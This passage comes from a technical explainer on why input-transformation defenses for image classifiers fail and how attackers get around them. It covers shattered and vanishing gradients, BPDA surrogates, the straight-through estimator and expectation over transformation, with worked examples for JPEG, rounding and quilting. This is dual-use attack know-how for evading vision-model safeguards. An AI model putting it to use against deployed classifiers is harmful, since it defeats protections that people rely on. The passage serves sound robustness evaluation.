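The other difference is that the printed objective does not square the mismatch. Whenever some mismatch remains, the solution is the same as in the squared problem with the penalty multiplied by the size of that mismatch. The smoothing strength therefore varies from image to image, so Moreau's theorem, which assumes a fixed penalty, no longer applies directly. Even so, the problem does not produce the flat steps that rounding does.

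Guo and colleagues call total variation minimization hard to differentiate because it involves "solving a complex minimization of a function that is inherently random". That complexity and randomness only make differentiation inconvenient. Guo and colleagues dismiss median filtering as a probably weak defense because an attacker can backpropagate through it, and by that criterion total variation minimization is closer to median filtering than to quilting.

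### Image quilting

Image quilting was developed in computer graphics to synthesize textures. Guo and colleagues adapted it as a defense by building a database of one million 5×5-pixel patches, sampled at random from ImageNet training images. At each position on a grid over the input image, the algorithm finds the database patches closest in pixel values to the patch there. It uses the nearest one in some of their experiments and a random one of the ten nearest in others. Neighboring patches overlap, and a graph cut finds the least visible seam to decide which patch supplies each pixel in the overlap. The finished image was meant to contain only pixels that no attacker had changed.

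Quilting treats a color patch of this size as a point in 75 dimensions and replaces it with the nearest of a million stored patches, much as rounding replaces a number with the nearest whole number. The derivative is therefore zero until a different stored patch becomes nearest, at which point the output jumps. The seams depend only on the patches being joined, so they change only when a patch does. Because a fixed database allows only finitely many output images, quilting's output can change only by jumping.

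The jumps are not hard to find for someone who has the database. Let p be the input patch, a its nearest neighbor and b another stored patch. A perturbation δ makes b closer than a when

2δ · (b − a) > ‖p − b‖² − ‖p − a‖²

Suppose the attacker may change each value by 8 gray levels, and a and b differ by 20 levels on average. If each change has the same sign as b − a, the left side is 2 · 8 · 20 · 75 = 24,000. If the root-mean-square distance from p is 30 levels for a and 34 for b, the right side is 75 · (34² − 30²) = 19,200. The left side is larger, so b takes a's place. The formula gives the direction and distance to the jump, which the zero gradient does not.

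Image quilting is non-differentiable, as Guo and colleagues say. They attribute this to the discrete choice of patch, and add that the graph cut makes smooth approximations harder to build.

### What the software returns

Attackers usually compute derivatives with libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which record each operation on the forward pass and work backward through the record. If an operation isn't recorded, the library can't differentiate through it, even if the operation is smooth.

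A total variation solver from an ordinary image library will break the gradient, because automatic differentiation doesn't record operations run outside the framework. TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* gives an example that squares a variable in TensorFlow, averages the result in NumPy, a separate numerical library, and returns to TensorFlow. The gradient comes back as None, Python's marker for no value, even though averaging is a smooth operation. PyTorch has the same problem, and its documentation recommends writing a custom function for computations that rely on non-PyTorch libraries. In the forum thread *Numpy operations in pytorch autograd*, a user had called the detach function, which breaks the record of operations, and was advised to rewrite the code with PyTorch operations or write the backward step by hand.

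Programmers can also turn the recording off. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, operations in "no-grad mode" are not recorded, even when their inputs need gradients. It recommends a faster version of this mode for data processing and model evaluation. A developer could easily regard an input transformation as data processing, follow this advice, and shatter the gradient.

PyTorch and TensorFlow return different gradients for rounding. PyTorch's table of derivatives, in a copy on Gemfury, lists zeros for rounding, truncation and the sign function. In the forum thread *Torch.round() gradient*, PyTorch returns 0 for the input 1.5, where the derivative doesn't exist. TensorFlow's source code, in a copy on Code Climate, returns None for rounding and for conversion to whole numbers, but zeros for the sign function. It also marks comparisons such as "greater than", the basis of thermometer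 encoding, as non-differentiable.

If the gradient is all zeros, PGD runs to the end without a warning and finds no adversarial example. If it is None, the attack usually fails with an error as soon as it tries to use the gradient, but TensorFlow has an option that replaces None with zeros, and an evaluator who turns it on loses that warning. The safest behavior is to raise an error, as TensorFlow does for an ordinary operation for which nobody has written a gradient. The guide presents this as a deliberate choice.

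### Numerical failures

Limited numerical precision can round a nonzero gradient to zero, even when the software has recorded the operations needed to compute it. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a score of 11 and the wrong label a score of 0. Under cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the wrong label's score equals the probability of that label, here about e⁻¹¹, or 0.00002. PGD can still follow the derivative's sign. Multiplying both scores by 10 changes no prediction and makes the network no harder to fool, but the derivative becomes e⁻¹¹⁰, about 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0 and the attack stops.

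Gradients can also become too large. When Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off some of a network's internal values and scales up the rest, the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero and the gradients exploded. They had to repair the computation before the attack worked.

Total variation can cause a related failure because its formula takes square roots of sums of squares. PyTorch's documentation gives infinity as the gradient of the square root at zero. Where two neighboring rows are identical, a direct implementation multiplies this infinity by the zero derivative of the squares, which gives NaN ("not a number"). The NaN then spreads to the gradient of every pixel that feeds into that square root. Total variation minimization makes images flatter, so it tends to produce inputs that trigger this failure.

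### A correct gradient that leads nowhere useful

In all the cases so far, the gradient is zero or the software fails to compute it. Even a finite, nonzero, correctly computed gradient can fail to lead to an adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues found this in a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to study adversarial examples rather than as a defense.

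LID describes how an input's distances to its neighbors grow. Let r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_k be the distances from an input to its k nearest neighbors in a batch of clean examples. The estimate is

LID = −1 / ( (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) )

Local intrinsic dimensionality is high when all k neighbors are about equally far away. Ma and colleagues computed it from the activations at each layer of a network, found larger values for adversarial examples than for normal images, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart.

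Athalye and colleagues also tried to fool the detector by adding a penalty for high LID to the attacker's loss. The attack succeeded 0% of the time, even with no limit on how much it could change the image. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so this one must have been stuck. They traced the problem to the neighbors. The gradient gives a direction relative to the k examples that are nearest now, but the best solution may have different neighbors.

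For example, suppose k = 2 and the clean examples are three points in a plane, A at (0, 3), B at (−5, 0) and C at (5, 0). The attacker can move an input along the horizontal axis and wants a low LID.

| Position of input | Nearest example | Second nearest | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, at 3.00 | B and C tied, at 5.00 | 3.9 |
| 1 | A, at 3.16 | C, at 4.00 | 8.5 |
| 1.6 | A and C tied, at 3.40 | A and C tied, at 3.40 | infinite |
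| 3 | C, at 2.00 | A, at 4.24 | 2.7 |
| 4 | C, at 1.00 | A, at 5.00 | 1.2 |

The gradient at 1 is correct that moving left, away from C, lowers the LID. An attack starting there moves to 0 and stops, with an LID of 3.9. It would have reached a much lower LID by moving right until C became the nearest example, but following the gradient at 1 leads away from C.

PyTorch's derivative table has the same split. When a program picks the k smallest distances, the distances have a gradient but the positions of the chosen examples do not. Image quilting uses only the chosen patch, so its gradient disappears. LID also uses the distances, so an attacker gets a plausible gradient with no sign that anything is wrong.

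Athalye and colleagues got past the detector without using its gradient. They attacked the original classifier as if there were no detector, but continued until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong label. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, about 4 gray levels, accuracy fell to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of these adversarial examples as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

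## Why are there still misclassified inputs close to the original image?

A gradient of zero does not change which inputs f(g(x)) misclassifies. For the defense to work, g would have to map every input within the perturbation budget to an image that f classifies correctly. This is hard because the output of a useful g has to change with its input, so an attacker can still influence that output, and because f is usually about as easy to fool near g(x) as near x.

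### What a useful transformation has to do

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) gives a geometric explanation of why compression might defend a network. Natural photographs fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images, and adversarial examples might lie just outside it, where the network has not been trained. Most image datasets consist of JPEG files, so compressing an altered image again might return it to the region where the network is reliable, much as projecting a point onto a surface undoes any movement at right angles to that surface.

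One test of the idea used ImageNet, the fast gradient sign method and JPEG compression at quality 75. An attack with a budget of 1 gray level lowered the average probability of the network's original label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. At 5 and 10 gray levels, compression barely helped. A second test randomly shuffled the pixel changes that JPEG had made and added them to the adversarial images instead of compressing the images. The probability did not recover, so compression does something more specific than adding noise.

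However, a projection removes only movement at right angles to the surface, so an attacker can still move along it. Some changes no larger than ε must alter the output of g. If g gave the same output for any two images within ε of each other, it would give the same output for every image, because a series of such changes can turn any image into any other. A classifier could not use that output to tell images apart.

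*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy example to explain why it is difficult to make the output change only far away from real images. Each image has a single pixel with a value between 0 and 1, a range divided into m equal stripes that belong alternately to two classes. The defense rounds the pixel to one of k levels. If k is much smaller than m, each level covers stripes of both classes, and accuracy collapses. If k is close to m, the levels are so close together that a small change moves the pixel from one to the next.

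Chen and colleagues also counted how many different outputs an attacker can reach from one image. For a CIFAR-10 image and a palette of 300 colors, the median count was about 300²⁷⁶. We can make a similar estimate for rounding to 3 bits when the attacker can change each value by up to 8 gray levels. The rounding thresholds are 36.4 levels apart, and a value can reach a second output if it lies within 8 levels of a threshold, which is true for 16 of every 36.4 levels, or 44%. That is about 1,350 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the attacker can choose among about 2¹³⁵⁰ outputs, and the defense holds only if f labels all of them correctly.

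Whether f misclassifies any of the reachable outputs depends on how sensitive it is around g(x). Designers choose g so that g(x) looks like an ordinary image, and a normally trained network misclassifies inputs very close to most ordinary images. Chen and colleagues assume this and conclude that one of these misclassified inputs is "very likely" to be among the reachable outputs. The assumption does not hold for a network that adversarial training has already made robust, but that robustness comes from the training rather than from g.

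### Rounding and a linear score

The effect of rounding is easy to calculate for a linear score, the model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples. Let s be the distance between neighboring rounding levels, and let the attacker raise a pixel by ε, where ε is smaller than s. If the next threshold is less than ε away, the output jumps by s. Otherwise it stays the same. If the pixel is equally likely to be anywhere between two thresholds, it crosses one with probability ε/s, and the expected change in the output is

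(ε/s) · s + (1 − ε/s) · 0 = ε

This is exactly the change the attacker would get without rounding. The same holds when ε is larger than s, because the pixel then crosses some thresholds for certain and one more with a probability that makes up the remainder.

Now let the score be Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the rounded value of pixel i and wᵢ is its weight. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε. The expected change in the score is ε · Σ|wᵢ|, again the same as without rounding.

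With 3 bits, the rounding levels are s = 36.4 gray levels apart, so an attacker with ε = 8 gray levels can push 8/36.4, or about 22%, of the pixel values across a threshold in the direction they want. In a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 675 of the 3,072 values. Each of them changes by 36.4 gray levels, or 1/7 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the rest do not change. If the average weight has size m, the score changes by 675 · m/7, or about 96m, the same as for the network without rounding.

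The actual change varies from image to image, but not by much. If the weights are all the same size and the positions of the pixels are independent, the standard deviation is about 3.3m. Neighboring pixels are not independent, however. In a patch of even blue sky, for example, either all of them cross the threshold or none do. This dependence increases the spread but leaves the expected value unchanged.

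The calculation makes three assumptions.

- **Uniform positions.** Pixel values must be spread evenly between the thresholds. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, report a figure that allows a check. If positions are uniform, rounding moves a value by s/√12 in root-mean-square terms, which for 3 bits and 3,072 values gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.29. He and colleagues measured an average of 2.27 on CIFAR-10. Other distributions could produce the same average, but a strong departure from uniformity would probably show.
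- **Linearity.** A real network is only roughly linear, and rounding makes the changes coarser. In ℓ2 terms, 675 jumps of 36.4 gray levels move the network's input by about 3.7, whereas 3,072 changes of 8 gray levels move it by 1.74. The network may respond to the coarser change more or less strongly than a linear score would.
- **No clipping.** A pixel at gray level 10 already rounds to 0, so lowering it has no effect on the output, although it would have one without rounding. Images with large areas of pure black or white therefore give the attacker less to work with.

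### A clear trend with zero slope

Rounding has a derivative of zero, yet the attacker can expect a change of ε. Averaging shows how both can be true. Let ḡ(x) be the average of g over a window of width s centered on x. The slope of such an average is the difference between the values of g at the two ends of the window, divided by the width:

ḡ′(x) = [g(x + s/2) − g(x − s/2)] / s

The ends of the window are exactly one step apart, so the window always contains one threshold and the outputs at its ends differ by s. The average therefore has slope 1 everywhere, although g has slope 0 almost everywhere.

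With 3-bit rounding, a window one full step wide around gray level 90 runs from 71.8 to 108.2 and contains one threshold, at 91.07. The output is 72.9 over 53% of the window and 109.3 over the remaining 47%, which averages to 90. The same calculation at 91 gives 91. Averaging over a full step therefore removes the effect of rounding, except near black and white, where the levels run out.

The slope varies more when the window is narrower. With a width of 8 gray levels, it is 0 if there is no threshold inside the window and 36.4/8, or about 4.6, if there is one. As the window shrinks, it almost never contains a threshold, and the slope approaches the derivative, which is zero almost everywhere.

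An attacker has only one copy of each pixel and can't average over its possible positions. But an image has thousands of pixels, each at its own distance from a threshold, and adding up their contributions to the network's score has a similar averaging effect. An attack on a single pixel would fail 78% of the time, while an attack on all 3,072 values at once changes the score by close to the expected amount.

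### Which perturbations survive JPEG

JPEG rounds the coefficients of the discrete cosine transform (DCT) instead of the pixels, so the attacker's success depends on how far they can move a coefficient relative to its divisor. The transform is orthonormal, so it preserves ℓ2 length. If the attacker changes the brightness of all 64 pixels in a block by 8 gray levels, up or down, the change has length √(64 · 8²) = 64, regardless of the signs. The signs determine how this length is divided among the 64 coefficients.

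If every pixel goes up, the first coefficient rises by 64 and the others do not change. If the signs of the pixel changes are irregular, the effect spreads over all the coefficients, and each changes by about 8.

The divisors vary widely. In the example table for brightness in the JPEG standard, CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), the divisor for the average brightness is 16, while the 16 divisors for the patterns that are finest in both directions range from 68 to 121, with a mean of 100. According to ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), an annex to the standard, these values reflect what people can see. They don't reflect which patterns a neural network responds to.

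The next table gives the largest change that a budget of 8 gray levels allows in each of four coefficients. Each row uses the whole budget for the block, so an attacker can't make all four changes at once.

| Pattern in the block | Divisor at quality 50 | Largest change | Change in rounding steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 16 | 64 | 4.0 |
| Gradual change from left to right | 11 | 58 | 5.3 |
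| Finest horizontal pattern | 61 | 58 | 1.0 |
| Finest pattern in both directions | 99 | 53 | 0.5 |

Raising the average of a JPEG block by 8 gray levels raises its first coefficient by 64, which is exactly four steps of 16. Rounding therefore doesn't affect the change, and the decoded block comes out exactly 8 gray levels brighter unless it was already close to white. Color works in much the same way because its first divisor is 17, which is close to 16. A 224-by-224 image has 784 blocks, and the attacker can brighten or darken each one separately and add gradual changes within it.

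Fine patterns behave differently because most of their coefficients in photographs are close to zero, far from the nearest rounding threshold. A perturbation that adds about 8 to such a coefficient is rounded away. The first coefficient ranges over roughly 2,000 units in steps of 16, so its position within a step is close to random and even a small change survives rounding on average.

This explains why JPEG undoes many ordinary attacks. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the restored accuracy mainly to the suppression of high-frequency content. The arithmetic also fits the results of Dziugaite and colleagues, who wrote that they did not yet understand why JPEG reverses small perturbations. At quality 75 the divisors are half as large, and the smallest is 5, so a coefficient must change by at least 2.5 to move from zero to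 the next level. An evenly spread perturbation of 1 gray level adds only about 1 to each coefficient. A perturbation of 10 gray levels adds about 10, which is enough for 23 of the 64 brightness patterns. Dziugaite and colleagues did not measure the coefficients, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

It also suggests how an attacker can get around the compression. Fardin and colleagues found that at quality 50, at least 95% of the energy in the average and low-frequency patterns survived, compared with 56.5% in the high-frequency ones. They also report that a perturbation optimized through JPEG moves toward the low and middle frequencies. In *Improving the JPEG-Resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made perturbations smoother by shrinking and re-enlarging the image at each step of the attack. They crafted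 the images on one face-recognition network and tested them on others. Against one of the test networks, compression at quality 50 reduced the success rate of the plain attack from 40.3% to 31.1% and that of the smoothed attack from 56.3% to 49.0%, so the plain attack kept 77% of its success and the smoothed attack 87%.

Total variation minimization also lets coarse changes through. Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change the differences between neighboring pixels, so the solution rises by the same constant. A pattern of large lighter and darker areas adds differences only along their borders. Image quilting is harder to analyze this way, but Chen and colleagues expect their argument to extend to defenses that work on patches instead of pixels.

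### Images that the transformation leaves unchanged

The defense is especially easy to bypass if g has fixed points, meaning images a for which g(a) = a. If f misclassifies a fixed point within the budget, the defended classifier misclassifies it too, because f(g(a)) = f(a). An attacker can check this without a gradient of g.

Rounding an already rounded image changes nothing, so every rounded image is a fixed point of bit-depth reduction. The spacing between rounding levels determines whether any fixed point lies within an ℓ∞ budget of 8 gray levels of the original. With 3 bits, the rounding levels are 36.4 apart and 56% of values are more than 8 from the nearest one, so a photograph will practically never have a fixed point in range. With 4 bits, the rounding levels are exactly 17 apart. Every whole-number gray value is within 8 of one rounding level and at least 9 from any other, so the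 only fixed point in range is the rounded original. With 5 bits, the rounding levels are 8.2 apart and most values have two in range, so the attacker has an enormous number of fixed points to choose from.

He and colleagues searched only among rounded images, with no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with 3 bits, they found a misclassified image for every test image they attacked, at an average ℓ2 distance of 2.32 from the original. This was only slightly farther than the nearest rounded image, which was 2.27 away on average. The composite also misclassifies closer images that are not rounded, and an attack that allowed them needed an average distance of only 0.945.

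Fixed points also matter for defenses that use generative models. Defense-GAN replaces the input with a similar image that a generator network can produce, on the theory that such images are safe. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce, and a perfect version of the defense would return these unchanged. The real defense searches for the replacement by gradient descent, which is imperfect and alters even these images. This gave the defense some unintended protection, because it made this attack fail and Athalye and colleagues had to use another one, which succeeded 45% of the time.

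### Nearby errors are likely, but this is not a proof

The argument so far makes it likely that a misclassified input lies within the perturbation budget. It doesn't prove this for any particular image, because it relies on averages, a rough linear model and the network's sensitivity around g(x).

There is a theorem that needs none of these assumptions, but it applies to noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, the ℓ2 distance from the original image to the nearest error is

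d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1% the distance is 0.23. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5, so random changes rarely cause an error even though there is one more than 20 times closer.

If a classifier of any other shape gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within the same distance, −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), of an error. This result, known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, makes no assumption about the classifier, so it holds for f(g(x)) whatever its gradient. To keep half the noisy images more than 0.5 away from an error at σ = 0.1, the composite would have to make fewer than 3 mistakes per 10 million noisy images. Ford and colleagues tested bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and total variation minimization on ImageNet images with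 Gaussian noise and found that none of them improved accuracy.

The original image is not noisy, so it could in principle lie in a region with no errors nearby. The evidence for original images is experimental. Ford and colleagues used PGD to look for the errors nearest to original images in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most distances were close to those the linear formula predicts. They did not repeat this measurement for networks behind an input transformation.

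The premise most likely to fail is that values are spread uniformly between thresholds. If pixel values cluster tightly around levels that are far apart, no change within the budget crosses a threshold, and rounding removes the perturbation completely. Images of handwritten digits come close to this, but photographs do not. Chen and colleagues found no clearly separate clusters among the roughly 4 million distinct colors in the CIFAR-10 training images. The fine patterns in JPEG also violate the premise, but that alone does not protect the classifier, because the attacker can put the whole budget into the coarse patterns, where the premise holds.

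## How can an attacker replace the missing gradient?

An attacker can run the real transformation forward and then, when working back from the loss to the pixels, use the derivative of a similar but smoother function. Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It gives the attacker a direction in which to change the image, but not the true gradient, which is zero when the transformation rounds. The attacker then checks on the real system whether the change worked.

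### Replacing one factor in the chain rule

The gradient of the composite classifier f(g(x)) is a product of two factors:

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · v, where v = ∇_z L(θ, z, y) at z = g(x)

Here v is the network's gradient with respect to the transformed image, and J is the Jacobian of g. The network is usually an ordinary one, so v is sound and the trouble lies in J. BPDA keeps v and replaces J with the Jacobian J_h of a surrogate h, a differentiable function close to g:

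estimate = J_h(x)ᵀ · v

The surrogate enters only through J_h, because v still comes from the real transformed image. A PGD attack that uses this estimate starts at a random point within the budget and repeats five steps:

1. Apply the real g to the current image xₜ to get zₜ.
2. Run the network on zₜ and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to zₜ, which gives v.
4. Multiply v by J_h(xₜ)ᵀ.
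5. Move every input value by α in the direction of the sign of the result, and clip it to within ε of the original.

The attacker tests the final x′ on f(g(x′)), without the surrogate, and counts a success only if the label is wrong. A bad surrogate can therefore make the attack fail, but it can't produce a false success.

In PyTorch this takes one line of code, which feeds the network h(x) + detach(g(x) − h(x)). On the forward pass the two copies of h(x) cancel, leaving g(x). On the backward pass detach blocks gradients through everything in its brackets, so only the derivative of the first h(x) remains. This means g can be an ordinary JPEG library that PyTorch cannot differentiate.

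Athalye and colleagues define BPDA for any layer of a network, not only an input transformation, and note that it can also help when a layer is differentiable but its gradient is not useful. In their attacks, BPDA often needed more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly inaccurate.

### The identity as surrogate

Most of these transformations return an image close to the original, so the simplest surrogate is h(x) = x. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. The attacker computes the network's gradient at g(x) and uses it directly to update x.

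A network rounds three pixels to 3 bits and computes the score z₁ − z₂ + z₃ from the rounded values. The pixels have gray levels 90, 97 and 60, and the attacker wants to raise the score by changing each by at most 8 levels. The pixels round to 72.9, 109.3 and 72.9, so the score is 36.4. The true gradient is (0, 0, 0) because no pixel lies exactly on a rounding threshold. If the attacker uses the identity function as a surrogate for rounding when computing the gradient, the result is (1, −1, 1). A step of 8 levels per pixel in that direction gives 98, 89 and 68, which round to 109.3, 72.9 and 72.9 and raise the score to 109.3.

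The same attack in steps of 2 levels looks like this.

| Step | Pixels | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90, 97, 60 | 72.9, 109.3, 72.9 | 36.4 |
| 1 | 92, 95, 62 | 109.3, 109.3, 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 94, 93, 64 | 109.3, 109.3, 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 3 | 96, 91, 66 | 109.3, 72.9, 72.9 | 109.3 |
| 4 | 98, 89, 68 | 109.3, 72.9, 72.9 | 109.3 |

The second step changes nothing, so an attack that stopped as soon as the score failed to rise would miss the gain at the third step. The third pixel never contributes because its next threshold is 31 levels away, but moving it does no harm. The score rises by 72.9 here because two of the three pixels happened to lie near a threshold. Averaged over all possible pixel positions, the rise would be 24, the same as without rounding.

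The identity trick predates its use in attacks. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) studied how to train networks whose units switch on or off at random, so that a network could skip part of its computation. The switch has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so training stalls for the same reason that PGD does. One of their remedies, which they credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, was to backpropagate through the switch as if it were the identity function. They called this the straight-through estimator.

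Bengio and colleagues compared the straight-through estimator with several alternatives on handwritten digits, including an unbiased estimator, which is correct on average. The straight-through network had the lowest test error, 1.39%, against 1.89% for the network trained with the unbiased estimator. This was a small experiment, but it fits attackers' later finding that a wrong gradient can still be useful. Bengio and colleagues call the straight-through estimator "clearly" biased. They say it has the right sign for a single layer of such units, but that this is no longer guaranteed with more layers.

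### Other surrogates

The identity can't stand in for thermometer encoding, which turns one number into a list. Athalye and colleagues replaced entry k of an l-level code with a ramp:

h(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" defines the real code as the "floor" of this ramp, but it has to be the ceiling. For a pixel at 0.66 and ten levels, the sixth ramp equals 0.06. Rounding up gives the correct entry, 1, while rounding down gives 0. This error doesn't affect the attack, which needs only the ramp's derivative.

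That derivative is 1 for every threshold below the pixel's value and 0 for every threshold above it, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the network's derivatives over all the entries that are on. This substitute is crude because it ignores entries that a small change would turn on. For a pixel at 0.69, a change of just over 0.01 would turn on entry 7, but the ramp for entry 7 is still flat there. If the network's derivatives add up to −2 over the first six entries and the seventh is +5, the attack lowers the pixel when it should raise it. Athalye and colleagues defeated the encoding with the original ramp, although a steeper one centered on each threshold, running from 0.65 to 0.75 for entry 7, would avoid this particular mistake.

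For rounding, Shin and Song use

h(v) = round(v) + (v − round(v))³

The approximation round(v) + (v − round(v))³ has derivative 3(v − round(v))², which is 0 at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 at the halfway points. Its largest error is 0.5³ = 0.125, also at the halfway points. It gives the flat stretches of rounding a slope, but it still jumps by 0.75 at the halfway points, where rounding jumps by 1.

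Another surrogate cuts off a Fourier series after K terms:

h(v) = v − (1/π) · Σ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · sin(2πkv) / k, for k from 1 to K

With more terms, the curve follows the steps more closely by oscillating around each flat stretch, so its slope alternates between positive and negative. With ten terms, the number Reich gives for an earlier differentiable JPEG, the slope is negative over about 48% of the range. The table gives the derivatives at four points.

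| Value v | Real rounding | Identity | Cubic | Fourier, 10 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 | −1.0 |
| 2.44 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | −3.9 |
| 2.49 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 19.5 |

At 2.44 a small increase would cross the threshold at 2.5, yet the Fourier slope is strongly negative. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared how closely the two functions reproduce JPEG on 1,000 ImageNet images. The cubic had the lower average error at every quality setting. The comparison covered only the output, so it doesn't show which derivative produces the better attack.

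For bit-depth reduction, using the identity or the cubic makes almost no difference to an ℓ∞ attack, because each pixel is rounded separately, both derivatives are positive, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. JPEG is different because each pixel influences many coefficients. Its Jacobian is A · D · B, where A holds the steps after rounding, D the derivatives of the roundings, and B the steps before rounding. If every derivative in D is 1, the steps in A undo those in B. Leaving aside chroma subsampling and clamping, the product is the identity matrix, and the divisors don't affect the backward pass. Treating only the rounding as the identity therefore amounts to treating all of JPEG as the identity. Fardin and colleagues treat only the rounding this way and present the method as new for adversarial perturbations, but Athalye and colleagues had already used the identity for JPEG in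 2018.

With the cubic, D depends on the image. A coefficient of 39 with a divisor of 16 gets a weight of 0.57, while a fine pattern with a coefficient of 8 and a divisor of 99 gets 0.02. JPEG will probably delete any small change to the fine pattern, so the low weight helps by directing the attack toward changes that are more likely to survive.

Reich, Debnath and colleagues keep the cubic and add the steps that Shin and Song left out, which are rounding down and clipping the quantization table and clipping the decoded pixels. They replace the rounding down with a shifted cubic. They replace each clip with a function that has a slope of 0.001 outside the range, so a clipped value still passes on some gradient.

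Reich's thesis measures how closely this matches OpenCV's JPEG on 14 test images, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. An increase of 3 decibels means about half the squared error. Over all quality settings, Shin and Song's version averages 38.7 decibels and the new one 42.6. The difference is larger at the ten lowest settings, where they average 31.1 and 38.3. Another variant uses the true rounding and clipping in the forward pass and the surrogates' derivatives in the backward pass, which is BPDA. It reaches 41.1 at the lowest settings, and Reich reports that its gradients work better than the plain straight-through estimator's constant gradient of 1.

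An attacker who doesn't know g can train a surrogate from examples. Liu and colleagues wanted adversarial images that still fool a classifier after being posted on Facebook, which compresses and filters uploads in undisclosed ways. They uploaded 3,000 images, downloaded the results, and trained a network ending in a differentiable JPEG layer to reproduce the changes. They set the JPEG quality to 92, the most common value in the downloaded files. The attack then backpropagated through this network. In the best cases, it raised the success rate by more than 60% over existing methods, though the platforms' upload limits restricted the tests to between 50 and 200 images each.

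### Averaging over random transformations

Total variation minimization and some versions of quilting make a new random choice each time they run, so a gradient from one run may not suit the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims at the average loss instead. If t is a random transformation, the attack follows

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)))] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)))]

and estimates the right-hand side at each step by averaging the gradients from n fresh draws of t. Each draw of total variation minimization drops half the input values, so the chance that ten draws all drop a particular value is 1 in 1,024, and only about 3 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would get no gradient at that step.

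An attack on a randomized defense has to draw new random transformations at every step. Xie and colleagues, whose 2018 defense randomly resizes and pads images, tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfitted to the fixed set. Their own attack, which drew new patterns at every step, lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

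Averaging gradients over random draws doesn't repair a shattered gradient. Suppose a defense adds a random offset before rounding and subtracts it afterward. The average output rises with the input at a slope of 1, but the derivative in each draw is zero, so the average derivative is also zero. The equation above fails when the output of each draw is discontinuous in the input. An attacker therefore uses BPDA within each draw and then averages the resulting gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did for total variation minimization and quilting.

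Even when gradients are usable, their average over random transformations can be too noisy to follow. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, built a defense from many random but differentiable transformations and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Standard EOT with ten draws per step lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 70.8%, while their improved attack lowered it to 6.3%. The improved attack averaged the network's raw scores before computing the loss, gave more weight to the gradient that passes through the network's shortcut connections, and combined several momentum terms to smooth out the noise. Drawing the order of the transformations once per step, instead of separately for each copy of the image, made the gradient estimate biased but less noisy. This change alone lowered accuracy under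 standard EOT to 51.4%.

### Should the surrogate also run forward?

An attacker could instead replace g with the surrogate in both the forward and backward passes and run an ordinary attack on the resulting smooth system. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding and "completely ineffective" against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby.

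The thermometer ramp shows the reason. A pixel at 0.66 has the code 1111110000, but the ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The network was trained on zeros and ones, so its gradient at these other values gives little information about how it behaves on the real code. If the attacker uses the identity in both passes, they attack f alone and ignore the defense. In the three-pixel example, raising the third pixel from 60 to 68 would then appear to add 8 to the score, although rounding removes the change.

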